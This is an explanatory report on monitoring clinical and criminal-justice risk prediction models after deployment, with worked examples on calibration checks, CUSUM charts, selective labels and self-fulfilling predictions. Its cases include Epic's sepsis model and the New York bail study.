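| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. In 183 alerts, or one in 38, it identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

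Epic and the researchers had measured different things. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two other studies.

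The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, in which the model's accuracy depended on when its scores were taken. The results were equivalent to an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which clinicians do when they suspect a serious infection. The model's scores apparently reflected signs of that suspicion in the patient's record, so they became accurate too late to be of much help.

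Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now adjust the model using their own past records.

The new version is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another,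 so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected.

Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate a model once per patient or hour by hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, the researchers found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, because alerts arrive throughout a patient's stay.

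The Epic case supports testing a model locally before use more than it supports checking it continuously, because the old version's main faults were there from the start. EuroSCORE and the veterans' score are evidence for repeating the test.

### Repeated errors that are hard to contest

Montana and colleagues note that a risk tool can make millions more judgments in its lifetime than a person. Judges make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary, so a defendant one judge misjudges might have fared better with another. If every court in a state uses the same faulty formula, everyone with the same record receives the same wrong score.

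An organisation can correct a shared error for everyone at once, but someone has to find it first, and the people it harms are badly placed to do so. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a defendant whom a tool rates as likely to miss court, although he intends to appear. If the judge jails him, he cannot show that he would have appeared.

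The chapter also describes software that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded carer. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. A human official would have seen at once that this answer was absurd, but the software had no place for the explanation. Both this software and the faulty software behind the convictions of hundreds of British postmasters over about 20 years did harm without machine learning.

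Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations could prevent many such errors by using models simple enough for people to check. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, she objects to "black boxes", models whose calculations are secret or too complicated to follow. Her main example is Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. COMPAS uses 137 factors that staff enter by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. With a short formula, a prisoner or lawyer could redo the calculation and find the mistake.

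Rudin argues that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although greater accuracy is the usual defence of black boxes. She adds that most methods perform about equally well on data in tables. In a contest to predict whether about 10,000 loan applicants would repay, her team's interpretable model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 73% for the best black box. This is only one dataset, but the result fits the earlier finding that simple formulas often match complex ones at predicting reoffending.

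An interpretable model makes it easier to check one person's score, but it drifts like any other model, so someone still has to compare its predictions with outcomes. The veterans' score is an ordinary regression, and so was the first Epic model, although Epic kept its formula private.

In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued that a statistical system needs feedback so that its operators can find and correct its errors, and that without feedback it can go on producing harmful results. An online shop that recommends the wrong books soon sees its sales fall. By contrast, the school district in Washington, DC dismissed more than 200 teachers because of low scores from an evaluation formula and had no way of learning whether they had been bad teachers. The objection applies equally to a court that never follows up the people it scores, although the teacher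 formula rated past work rather than predicting an event.

### Three versions of the argument

Calls for continuous checking range from a regular audit to human review of every decision, and the more demanding ones depend on more of the argument's premises.

| Version | What the organisation does | What the version assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Audits the model's total errors | Errors do serious harm, and accuracy may not carry over |
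| Middle | Audits the model and gives someone the power to change or suspend it | Errors do serious harm, accuracy may not carry over, and one model repeats its errors across many cases |
| Strong | Does all of this and also has a person review each case | All four premises, and reviewers can recognise wrong predictions |

Even the weak version requires more than many organisations do. Researchers in Birmingham found that health services rarely re-evaluate most predictive models, according to Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models* (2025). Audits also protect people only if organisations act on the findings. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original Epic model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better model.

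The middle version, which the argument above supports, deals with this by making someone responsible for acting on the results. A faulty model adds new errors every day, so the harm from a delay in stopping it grows with the number of cases. In practice, it is often unclear who should act and when. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that researchers widely recommend monitoring but have not settled what result should trigger action or who is accountable.

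Suspending a model can also be difficult once staff depend on it. The hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied could not switch off their sepsis alerts to compare the old and new versions silently, because they relied on the alerts to care for patients. An organisation that wants to be able to suspend a model therefore needs to plan what staff will do without it.

The strong version depends on the premise that people cannot contest errors themselves. If they could, an organisation could review only the decisions that people appealed. Drift and repeated errors show up in totals rather than in a single file, so they do not help justify reviewing every case. The strong version also assumes that reviewers can tell a wrong prediction from a right one, which none of the four premises establishes.

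### If a model needs constant correction, why use it?

Some critics would reject all three versions and say that a model that needs constant correction should not be in use. The EDPS and Wang and colleagues both hold that supervision cannot make up for a bad model. The first Epic model is an example. It ranked patients barely better than chance before clinicians ordered a blood culture, so adjusting its threshold could not have made it a useful early warning.

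But a model that needs continuous checking doesn't necessarily need constant correction. EuroSCORE kept ranking patients well for a decade while its estimates became too high, and analysts can often fix this fault by rescaling the estimates. Kolla and colleagues recommend such recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining on new data for large, lasting ones. A model that needs either repair every few years may still be worth using.

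A model that is often wrong may still be useful if false alarms are cheap. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022) describes a model that identified hospital patients likely to die within a year, so that staff could talk to them about their wishes. Each conversation saved about $8,400 if the model had identified the patient correctly and cost about $3,300 if it had not. On those figures, the programme breaks even if 28% of the model's flags are right.

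The same figures show why such a programme needs checking. If 30% of the flags are right, every 100 flags save $21,000 overall. If drift reduces that share to 25%, every 100 flags lose $37,500, and staff who see one patient at a time are unlikely to notice the change. In criminal justice, where a false alarm can put someone in jail, a far higher share of flags would have to be right to justify acting on them.

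### If a model beats people, why not leave it alone?

Defenders of predictive algorithms object that people should stop interfering with a model that predicts better than judges or doctors do.

A model's lead over people is measured at a particular place and time, and drift can erase it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that organisations often buy models developed for a different population or task, so they cannot rely on the vendor's figures. They suggest comparing a model with what the organisation would use without it, such as staff discretion or a hand-written rule for setting priorities. An organisation has to repeat that comparison to know whether the model is still ahead. The comparison may also show that a model that has drifted is still better than the alternative, in which case switching it off would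 make decisions worse.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* disputes the claim, sometimes made by defenders of predictive models, that it is unfair to demand more of a model because people are black boxes too. It argues that these models usually replace the procedures of an institution, such as a benefits office, rather than one person's private judgment. Institutions give reasons and hear appeals precisely because individual officials are biased and their reasoning is hard to see. Even a more accurate model makes some mistakes, and the people affected need a way to challenge them.

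The objection is much stronger against case review than against outcome checking. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, people ranked offenders less accurately than a model did. If such people could override the model freely, they might replace more right predictions than wrong ones. Outcome checking avoids this risk because comparing last year's predictions with what happened does not change any of last year's decisions.

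## How are predictions compared with what later happened?

To compare predictions with outcomes, an organisation has to start keeping records before it knows any outcomes. It later matches each prediction to what happened, measures the errors and compares them with limits it set in advance. If the errors exceed a limit, someone has to find out why and then repair the model, restrict it or switch it off.

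### Recording predictions and decisions

For each case, the organisation should store the date, the version of the model, the predicted risk, the recommendation and the final decision. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat predictions, decisions and outcomes separately. Suppose a tool rates a patient as low-risk, a nurse overrides it and orders a test, and the patient turns out to be seriously ill. If the log held only the final decision, evaluators would count the case as a success and overlook the tool's error.

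The log should hold the prediction that staff saw at the time. An analyst who recalculates it later may use test results that arrived after the decision, or data that someone has since corrected. Vanderbilt University Medical Center keeps the predictions its software makes in live use, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes how researchers there matched them to outcomes. In the study of the veterans' risk score, Kolla and colleagues instead recalculated every score with the original formula. This tests the formula fairly but could miss a fault in the live data feed.

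Organisations can also lose records by deleting them too soon. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at two British hospital trusts of a monitoring platform that kept its raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data after that period, so they could report two of their three kinds of check only for the other trust.

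### Waiting for outcomes and matching them

Every prediction has an outcome window, the period within which the event must happen for the prediction to count as correct. For the veterans' score it is 90 days, so Kolla and colleagues took each patient's last score in December and looked at outcomes the following March. An analyst should include only cases whose window has closed. If a tool predicts events over two years, almost everyone it scored last month will not yet have had the event, and the tool will seem to overestimate risk.

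Some outcomes also cost money to collect. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of outcomes that someone has to label by hand. It recommends a "silent trial" before launch, in which the model makes live predictions that staff do not see. The trial has to last longer if the outcome is rare or the window is long.

Matching predictions to outcomes can itself introduce errors. One of the Vanderbilt models predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge, but the medical center's records may not include readmissions to other hospitals. If a fifth of readmissions happened elsewhere and were not recorded, a perfectly calibrated model would appear to predict 25% too many.

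### Measuring errors and setting limits

The simplest measure of calibration is the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. If 500 people each have a predicted risk of 10%, the predicted number is 50. If 65 outcomes occur, the ratio is 1.3 and the model is underestimating risk. The Vanderbilt researchers calculated this ratio every month. An analyst should also calculate it separately for people at low, medium and high predicted risk, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall ratio. The analyst should also count the false alarms and misses at the threshold in use.

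Errors can cancel out between groups in the same way. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk and 100 of them have the outcome, so its predictions look perfect overall. If 72 of those outcomes occurred among 800 people in one group and 28 among 200 people in another, the actual rates were 9% and 14%. The model may be seriously underestimating the smaller group's risk, although 200 people are too few to rule out chance.

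Before it sees the results, the organisation should decide how much error it will tolerate, because it is tempting afterwards to excuse a tool everyone relies on. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets such limits for a laboratory model that detects antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The monitoring software raises an alert if the model detects fewer than 55% of resistant samples, correctly clears fewer than 90% of the others, or falls below the limit on either of two overall measures. An alert leads to immediate retraining, and the laboratory adopts the new version only if it ranks recent samples at least as well as the old one.

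Those limits are at the level the model had reached in its 2026 monitoring data. If the model really catches 55% of resistant samples, chance alone will put the measured figure below 55% in about half of all checks. A limit therefore has to include a margin for chance, and the size of that margin depends on the number of cases.

### How many outcomes does a check need?

Suppose a model gives a band of people a 10% risk, and their true risk has risen to 13%. The analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false signal if nothing has changed. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed, where p0 is the predicted risk and p1 is the true risk:

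n = (1.96 × √(p0 × (1 − p0)) + 0.84 × √(p1 × (1 − p1)))² / (p1 − p0)²

To detect that the true risk is 13% when the model predicts 10%, an analyst needs about 840 cases with known outcomes, including the many in which the predicted event did not happen. If the model were right, about 84 of the 840 people would have the outcome. The count would seldom exceed 101 by chance, so the analyst treats a higher count as a sign that the model underestimates the risk. If the true risk is 13%, the expected count is 109, and the actual count will exceed 101 about four times in five.

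An agency that places 50 people a month in this band needs about 17 months to collect 840 cases, and then has to wait for the last case's outcome window to close. The whole check takes about 20 months with a 90-day window, or 41 months with a two-year window like the one in Allegheny County. By the end of those 41 months, more than 2,000 people have received an estimate that was too low.

The size of the change affects this calculation most. The table uses the same power and false-signal rate throughout and doesn't include the time spent waiting for outcomes.

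| True risk, when the model predicts 10% | Cases needed | Time at 50 cases a month | Time for a group making up a tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7,250 | 12 years | 120 years |
| 13% | 840 | 17 months | 14 years |
| 15% | 320 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 20% | 86 | Under 2 months | 17 months |

The last column shows a serious problem with relying on outcome checking to protect minorities. If a moderate error affects only a tenth of the people scored, a local agency might stop using the tool before it has good statistical evidence of the error. Accepting a 10% chance of a false signal would only reduce 840 cases to about 670. Agencies could pool their data, but the combined figures might hide a fault that exists in only one agency.

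Large organisations can find enough cases much more easily. The veterans' score covers millions of patients, so an analyst could immediately find 840 people in almost any risk band, then wait 90 days to see their outcomes.

### Checking as results arrive: the CUSUM chart

The calculation above applies only if the analyst collects all 840 cases and tests them once. Few organisations would want to wait the roughly 17 months this takes. But if the analyst tests each month's cases separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false signal over that period is about 58%, even if the model's predicted risks are all correct. Each monthly test is also unlikely to detect a real rise from 10% to 13%, because among 50 people that means an average of 6.5 outcomes instead of 5.

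A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence over from one month to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and manufacturers use it to detect small, lasting changes in a production process. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) adapted it to risk predictions. Their version needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can use it to check a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the formula secret.

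The analyst first chooses the smallest error worth catching quickly, for example that the true odds of the outcome have become twice the predicted odds. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The chart then keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

Here S_t is the total after time point t, starting from zero. W_t, the evidence from the newest cases, is the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the observed outcomes if the odds had doubled, divided by their probability if the predictions were right.

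For a person with a predicted risk of 10%, doubling the odds would make the risk about 18%. If the outcome occurs, W is log(0.18/0.10), or about +0.60. If it does not, W is log(0.82/0.90), or about −0.10. Each W is added to a running total that can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results cannot delay the response to a new fault. Suppose the second, fourth and fifth of five such people have the outcome. After each person in turn, the total is 0, 0.60, 0.50, 1.10 and 1.70.

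When the total crosses a control limit, the chart signals. Franck and colleagues set the limit by simulation. At each time point, a computer generates thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the predictions are correct, and sets the limit so that only a small share of the simulated totals exceed it. Raising the limit reduces false signals but delays detection of real changes.

In their tests, Franck and colleagues let 0.5% of the totals exceed the limit at each time point. A perfectly calibrated model then produced its first false signal after an average of 205 to 234 time points. When the true odds were double the predicted odds, the chart signalled after an average of 20 to 37. Individual runs varied widely, however. With one case per time point, a tenth of the runs with a perfect model produced a false signal within about 41 time points, only slightly later than the average true detection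 at 37. A signal at that stage is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model has changed.

Those tests used predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each case provides less information when the outcome is rare, so detection would take longer for a tool that mostly predicts risks around 10%. A chart designed to detect doubled odds would also be poor at detecting the rise from 10% to 13%, because its running total still tends to fall at 13%. The analyst could design the chart for a smaller change, but detecting small changes takes many cases with any method. Detecting that a model overestimates risk, as EuroSCORE did, requires a second chart designed for lower odds.

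Analysts can also chart differences between groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, tracks the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Its developers tried three alarm limits and recommended none as a default. A limit tuned on one population will give a different rate of false alarms in another. They say a hospital has to weigh the clinical harm of a late alarm against the staff time wasted on a false one.

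### Finding the cause and repairing the model

A signal could mean that the model has become less accurate, but it could also come from a broken data feed, a change in how staff record the outcome, or chance. Franck and colleagues suggest asking whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions differ from those in the training data, and whether new kinds of case have appeared. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option to consider after an investigation, not as an automatic response. It recommends separate warning and stop limits, temporary suspension if safety is at risk, and a plan for returning to the previous version if an update goes wrong.

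*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends trying recalibration first, and retraining part or all of the model only if that fails. In the running example, the model predicted a risk of 10% but the actual risk was 13%, so the odds were about 1.34 times what it predicted. If the same correction applies at every level of risk, a 30% estimate becomes about 37%. This correction doesn't change the order in which the model ranks people, so it doesn't help if the ranking has become inaccurate.

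Retraining on a fixed timetable is an alternative to waiting for a signal. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using records from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model's AUC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in its training data, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. As with EuroSCORE, the AUC did not reflect this error. Retraining every six months raised the AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

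If errors exceed the limit in only one group or clinic, the organisation can stop using the tool there and make those decisions by its ordinary procedure. After a repair, the check has to continue on new cases, because the outcomes used to correct the model are not an independent test of the correction.

### Early warnings that need no outcomes

Because outcomes arrive late, many organisations also watch for changes they can measure immediately. One option is to compare the people a tool scores now with those in its training data. The population stability index (PSI) does this for one input at a time. The analyst divides the input into categories, such as age bands, and adds up the following quantity for each:

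(share now − share before) × log(share now / share before)

Identical populations give a PSI of zero. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alert when the index exceeds 0.25. Even if the share of defendants under 25 doubled from 20% to 40%, the index for two age bands (under 25, and 25 or over) would be only 0.20, too low to trigger an alert.

The share of cases a tool flags is even easier to track. If the invented tool from earlier sections flagged 18% of people last year and flags 25% this year, either the people or the data have changed. This warning does not work for every tool. The veterans' score, for example, ranks patients against one another, so anyone who defines high risk as the top tenth will always flag a tenth of them.

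Luis and colleagues tested three early warnings on two commercial products that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They ran past X-rays through the software rather than monitoring patients' care as it happened.

- To find unusual images, they compared the features of each X-ray with the rest. Few stood out, and most of those that did had image-quality problems that staff could fix.
- To find changes in the software's behaviour, they used CUSUM charts of how often it reported each abnormality, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The rates were stable for most abnormalities.
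- To find changes in the readers' behaviour, they asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was steady at one trust and rose at the other.

The researchers suggest that the rising agreement could be a sign of growing automation bias, but agreement would also rise if readers had correctly learned to trust a reliable product. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require the patients' true diagnoses, which this kind of monitoring does not use.

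That limitation applies to all early warnings. Okunola points out in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that indirect monitoring can miss changes that matter to patients, while direct monitoring needs outcome data that a hospital may not have. Suppose the people in the 10% band now have a risk of 13% because a local treatment centre has closed. If the model has no data on the centre, its inputs and the share of people it flags stay the same, so no early warning appears.

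Inputs can also shift without causing a model's errors. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 inputs to the veterans' score, including telehealth use, office visits and hospital stays. When they rebuilt the model without the inputs they suspected, its accuracy declined just as much. An organisation can use early warnings to decide when to look more closely, but it needs outcomes to learn whether the predictions have become worse.

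### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Even a long and careful comparison can give the wrong answer if the recorded outcome is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that criminal risk tools predict rearrest, a missed court date or a new conviction. The court observes a missed court date directly, but rearrest depends both on whether a person commits another offence and on whether the police find out.

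Suppose 1,000 released people live in each of two districts, and 300 in each commit a new offence. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the records show 150 rearrests in the first and 75 in the second. A model that predicts a 15% risk for people in the first district and 7.5% in the second is perfectly calibrated to these records. It would pass a check in each district, and a CUSUM chart would stay near zero for years. Yet it rates people in the first district as twice as risky as those in the second, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

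Collecting more outcomes would only make the analyst more confident in this result, and retraining would teach the new model the same pattern of arrests. The data might also mislead because decisions can hide outcomes or help cause them.

In a similar case from medicine, Mayo Clinic introduced a model called Control Tower in 2018 to find hospital patients who need palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness. The model estimates this need by predicting which patients will have a palliative care consultation (Faust, 2024). If a patient needs the care but no doctor asks for a consultation, the record shows no consultation, so a low score would count as a correct prediction even though the model is meant to find such patients.

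An analyst can detect this kind of fault only by using a second measure that is closer to the real aim. Researchers exposed the problem with Optum's ImpactPro by comparing its scores with how sick patients were instead of how much their care cost. Specialists could examine a random sample of patients with low Control Tower scores and judge whether they needed palliative care. To check predictions of reoffending, researchers could use confidential surveys to ask about offences the police never discovered, though people may not answer honestly.

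### Monitoring in hospitals

Most institutions monitored their models with ad hoc methods, according to interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* with people who work with the models. An official at a large academic medical center recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The official said the first improvement was to check each model at least once a year.

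*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal three-part monitoring programme now in place at Stanford Health Care. Staff check that the software is running without errors and that changes to other computer systems have not disrupted it. They check that it remains accurate as medical practice changes. They also check whether it still benefits patients and clinicians, which accuracy alone cannot establish.

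Each system at Stanford should have a plan that states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the figures change, and how. The hospital uses the results to decide which systems to update, modify or retire. Keyes and colleagues say that the effort and cost make this difficult for hospitals with fewer resources, and that people in a large organisation often disagree about what counts as success.

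Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, used an algorithm to predict which patients were likely to die and prompt their doctors to talk with them about their care. A routine check found that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy.

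## When do real outcomes give a misleading verdict on a model?

Real outcomes can be misleading evidence about a model when organisations act on its predictions, because their decisions can hide or change those outcomes. A court that jails a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial. A hospital that withholds treatment from a patient with a poor prognosis may bring about the death that the model predicted. An analyst with perfect records of both cases could still misjudge the model.

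### Outcomes that decisions hide

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes get recorded ("label" is the machine learning term for a recorded outcome). In bail cases, the record shows whether released defendants missed court, but not whether jailed defendants would have. A model's AUC and calibration therefore describe only the defendants whom judges released.

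An analyst might fill in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants using released defendants with the same score. If 15% of the released defendants missed court, the analyst assumes that 15% of the jailed ones would have too. This can fail because judges see things that the data omit. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a gang tattoo.

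Suppose 1,000 young defendants have the same score. Of the 200 with a gang tattoo, 60% would miss court if released, compared with 15% of the other 800. The judge jails everyone with a tattoo and releases the rest, and 120 of the 800 miss court. The analyst applies the same 15% rate to the jailed group and estimates that 30 of them would have missed court, when the true number is 120. A tool that gives all 1,000 a risk of 15% therefore looks perfectly calibrated, but if the court released everyone, 240 would miss court instead of the predicted 150.

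The data would look the same if the judge had jailed 200 people for a sullen manner that had nothing to do with risk. In that case, filling in 15% would be right.

### A simulation of bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using differences between judges. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 for whom a judge had made a release decision. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. Its AUC was 0.71, about the same as that of the better pretrial tools already in use.

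Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, assignment was almost random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Judges in the most lenient fifth released 83% of defendants. Those in the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%.

The researchers compared those stricter judges with a simple rule. The rule starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and jails those the model ranks as riskiest, until it has jailed as many people as the stricter judges did. It would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. The comparison doesn't require estimating any missing outcomes, because the outcome is known for everyone in the starting group.

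Letting the model make every decision is harder to simulate, because it would release some people whom judges had jailed. The simulated rule releases defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, until it reaches a chosen release rate. Kleinberg and colleagues used the real outcome for anyone the judge had released. For everyone else, they filled in the outcome from released defendants with similar records.

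In the published version of the study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) reported that the rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means missed court dates, although rearrests, including for violent crimes, also fell in the simulation. The gains were smaller in a second dataset of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing.

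These figures rest on several assumptions:

- judges follow the rule in every case;
- cases reach lenient and strict judges more or less at random;
- the recorded outcomes cover what courts care about;
- jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

The researchers assumed full compliance by judges to estimate the potential gain, not because they expected it. They tested the last assumption by taking the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. Even then, the rule kept 58% of its reduction in crime and 44% of its reduction in jailing, which left reductions of roughly 14% and 19%. Most of the reduction in crime came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released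 missed court.

The study is strong evidence that New York's judges often ranked defendants badly, but much weaker evidence of what a court would gain by showing judges a score they can ignore.

### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

A self-fulfilling prediction can be harder to notice than a hidden outcome, because the record is complete and matches the model's predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to give it only to patients with the best predicted survival. Researchers build a model from past records, and it predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy.

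But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most from it. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 25% to 50% for those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive at six months when only slow-growing tumours get it |
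|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours (1,000 patients) | 700 | 700 |
| Fast-growing tumours (1,000 patients) | 500 | 250 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The new policy causes 250 deaths within six months, yet the AUC rises because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. An analyst who tracked only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Ewen Harrison, a medical informatics specialist at the University of Edinburgh, gave a milder example in pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*. A hospital short of physiotherapists reserves intensive rehabilitation after knee surgery for the patients with the best predicted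 recovery. The others get fewer sessions and less encouragement, and recover more slowly, as predicted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC cannot fall under the following conditions. Before doctors have the model, they treat either everyone or no one. The model then splits patients into two groups, and doctors treat only the group with the better predicted outcome. The mix of patients stays the same, and the treatment does not make either group worse off. If doctors used to treat everyone, and the treatment helped the group that no longer gets it, the new policy does harm even though the AUC has not fallen. This is true however well the model ranked patients in the past.

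These conditions are narrow, because most real models use many variables and doctors' earlier treatment decisions usually varied from patient to patient. In the team's computer simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions appeared without extreme treatment effects and sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. But the simulations kept the two-group set-up, and the study used no patient data. The study therefore shows that a steady or rising AUC doesn't prove a model is safe, but it doesn't show how often such results mislead hospitals.

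Under the same basic set-up, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Patients treated now | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
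| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The first row applies to the centre in the radiotherapy example. The last row applies to a hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, so a lower AUC would be a good sign there.

### Calibration before and after

A calibration check would have given a warning in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 500 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 250 did. But an analyst could easily mistake the shortfall for drift and retrain the model on the new records. The retrained model would predict 25% survival for these patients and pass later calibration checks, while the centre would keep withholding a treatment that would double their survival rate.

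Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if a model was well calibrated on past data and remains so after doctors start using it, then for every group of patients, either the treatment has not changed or the change has not affected the outcome the model predicts. For example, if the model correctly predicted 50% survival under the old treatment policy and the new policy raises survival to 60%, the prediction of 50% is now wrong.

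The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. A model might identify patients whose survival does not depend on radiotherapy. Withholding radiotherapy from them would leave their survival and the model's calibration unchanged but spare them the side effects.

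A doctor also can't tell from a calibrated prediction whether treatment works. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a decision-maker sees a perfectly calibrated prediction but is wrong about how much treatment past patients received. The decision-maker therefore concludes that a beneficial treatment is harmful and withholds it. Disclosing the actual amount of past treatment corrects the mistake, so a developer could make a model safer by publishing the treatment policy behind its training data.

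### Helpful models that look worse

Many organisations use predictions to prevent the predicted outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and offer them help. If the help works, some students the model correctly identified will graduate, and those predictions will look like false alarms in the record.

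The invented tool from earlier sections flagged 1,800 of 10,000 people, and 400 of those flagged had the outcome. Suppose an agency now helps everyone the tool flags and prevents half of those 400 outcomes. The share of flags that look right falls from 22% to 11%, and the share of all outcomes the tool appears to catch falls from 40% (400 of 1,000) to 25% (200 of 800). The tool looks worse on both measures, even though it has not changed and 200 people have avoided the outcome because of it.

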